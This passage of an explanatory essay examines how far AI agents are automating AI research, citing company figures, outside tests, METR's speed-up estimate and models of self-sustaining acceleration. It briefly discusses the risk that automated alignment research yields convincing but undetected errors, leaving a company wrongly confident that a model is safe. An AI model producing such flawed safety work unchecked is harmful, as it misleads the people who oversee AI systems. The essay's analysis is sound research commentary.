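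In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, labour and compute appeared to be strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so a useful experiment requires more and more compute. In that version, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was about 0, and extra labour without extra compute would achieve almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on wages and research compute are limited. In a later paper with Cunningham and others, they call the findings inconclusive.

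The two models differ on whether a small experiment can identify a design that will work at large scale, which is also what people who argue over architectures disagree about. If it can, agents can do a lot with the chips they have. If many gains appear only in large runs, as the Chinchilla rule did, each test takes a lot of compute, and compute is the bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme form of this problem. Forecasters usually assume that capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms can raise capability without limit. The alternative is

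C = min(A, T) × T

With T = 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles C from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 1,000 leaves C at 100 until somebody buys more compute. Real algorithms probably fall between the two formulas, but under the second, a software breakthrough could be useless to a company that can't yet run it at the right size.

An experiment could help settle the value of ρ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or using agents in place of some of the people to save money. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

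Human labour can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, better technology lets agents do more work per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that need people. In the simplest case, research needs every task in fixed proportions, so if people have to do 10% of the work, agents can make research at most ten times as fast. Running more copies of the same agents doesn't raise that limit, but cutting the human share to 5% doubles it.

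Anthropic has run into a small version of this problem. As its model Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Engineering

Agents have made the most progress in engineering. The evidence includes public benchmarks and companies' self-reported figures. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark 15 months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

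In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

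OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may be due to a change in which tasks researchers delegate. On their own, the agents could handle 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

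Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Claude had reached AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", for 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

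These figures also come from the company, which based them on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The index measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much it contributes to progress. A company could automate a quarter of its work and get very little faster if the bottleneck is in the rest.

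Measures of code have the same weakness. Google's AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of self-improving systems, but only 11.9% of the proposed code changes involved little human interaction. OpenAI's composite score for self-improvement skills rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), OpenAI hasn't published all the tasks or explained how it combines them, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol can do 57.9% of AI research.

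### Two research questions without a score

Researchers outside the AI companies have run a harder test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of language models' personas and how to control them. The other was how a model trained on tables could detect that its data had changed. The answers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look them up.

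Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional graphics chips for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had to fix one bug in the surrounding software, but the agents solved every other technical problem. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

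The agents' early hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled those of the human authors, but the agents tested them poorly. They used small datasets, often hand-picked or artificial, and dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for using the model.

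They also handled criticism badly. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They gave serious and minor objections about equal weight. In the formula for discoveries, an agent like this will have a low p even if it starts with good ideas, because it discards them before testing them fairly.

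Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. But when the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they found nearly all the same faults, so the faults weren't limited to one model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the results can't show how well those models would do.

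### Choosing the next experiment

A test by Anthropic makes the models' research judgement look better. The company showed models real research sessions up to just before the researcher made a mistake, and checked whether the model could suggest a better next step. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But the test used only cases where the researcher had made a mistake, so it doesn't measure how often the model would have replaced a good decision with a bad one.

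How OpenAI's researchers use agents suggests that people still make most of the large decisions. OpenAI says high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write, and people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Infobae reports that some of the company's researchers said agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone scales it up.

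Agents do much better when someone has already defined success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from a research programme run by Anthropic, tested agents on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The agents looked for training methods and data to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while mostly preserving the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

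These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents could use benchmark scores to direct their search. The comparison shows that automated trial and error works well when there is a good score to guide it, but it doesn't show that the agents had better judgement. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas. Once people had chosen the problem and the benchmarks, the agents didn't seem to need help choosing a direction.

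Many important problems in alignment don't have such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A company might then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't. For example, a training method could reduce every kind of deception that researchers measure but have no effect on a kind they haven't thought of.

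### Originating ideas

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a smaller version of a test of whether a model trained only on pre-2017 text could invent the transformer. Owen and Bye chose a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and tested models that had never seen the paper introducing it. The agents could invent any method, and their goal was to match the technique's improvement in performance.

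The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement, even though the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This is better evidence about invention than ASI-Arch's many small gains, because the target was a specific advance that people had made. But the evidence covers only one technique, which people had published because it worked. Most human researchers would probably also fail to match it given the same problem.

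OpenAI researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea they identified. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one pretraining researcher credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with key insights during their joint work. Another said the main idea was his own but had started working well only after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

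These accounts depend on people's memories of long conversations, so they can't establish exactly who contributed what. But a suggestion that makes someone else's idea work can be a real contribution to a design. The forget gate, for example, was added to the LSTM later.

Most systems that improve themselves still leave the learning algorithm unchanged. AIDE², for example, ran for eight days without human help and found seven improvements to an agent's tools and instructions. ELITE raised a coding score from 60.0% to 85.6% without changing the underlying model. One exception is an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on new mathematics problems, but smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

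虎嗅网's account of these systems cites research in which checking proposed improvements took 75% to 94% of the total cost. This makes it harder to solve the problem by generating more ideas. As of 30 November 2026, the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, said that AI proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge the results.

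### Is AI research already faster?

Anthropic's threshold for research automation is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. That is consistent with Claude leading 26% of the work, because a bottleneck elsewhere can hold back the whole process. Critics had also complained that Anthropic never separated AI's contribution from that of extra compute, data and human research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Tom's Hardware, called an earlier report a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster with AI and not a system improving itself.

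METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the additional progress, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

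This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI research, but it is hard for outsiders to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it applies to tasks that are easy to measure. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report. METR's result can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because a speed-up near 1.9 times is too close to it. METR concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training.

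### When a speed-up would sustain itself

Progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if progress would speed up even without more human researchers or training compute. To test for this, they follow one improvement around the feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and Denain's combined benchmark score.

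Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15% more productive. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the paper assumes that 15% more effort eventually brings about 15% more efficiency. Each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so a 15% gain adds roughly one more point, and the cycle can repeat.

They roughly estimate the real gain at 9% per point. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and models have since gained about 16 points. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is about what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to slightly more than half a point of further improvement, then to about 0.3, and the effect fades. A 15% gain per point would have required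 engineers to become about nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain works out at only 4.4% per point. But if algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Ho guesses, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, below the 9% estimate, and the conclusion reverses. The paper also says the gain per point is probably rising as models improve.

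Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training depends on two processes that each account for half the cost, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces the total cost by 49.5%, and further improvements to it can save at most another 0.5% of the original cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt.

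This could happen if agents master engineering but people still have to choose the experiments and supply the most important ideas. Progress would speed up while agents removed delays in coding and monitoring, then slow once those delays were gone. If agents also learn to choose experiments and invent better designs, the acceleration could last much longer. METR's result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because either could double the pace for a year.
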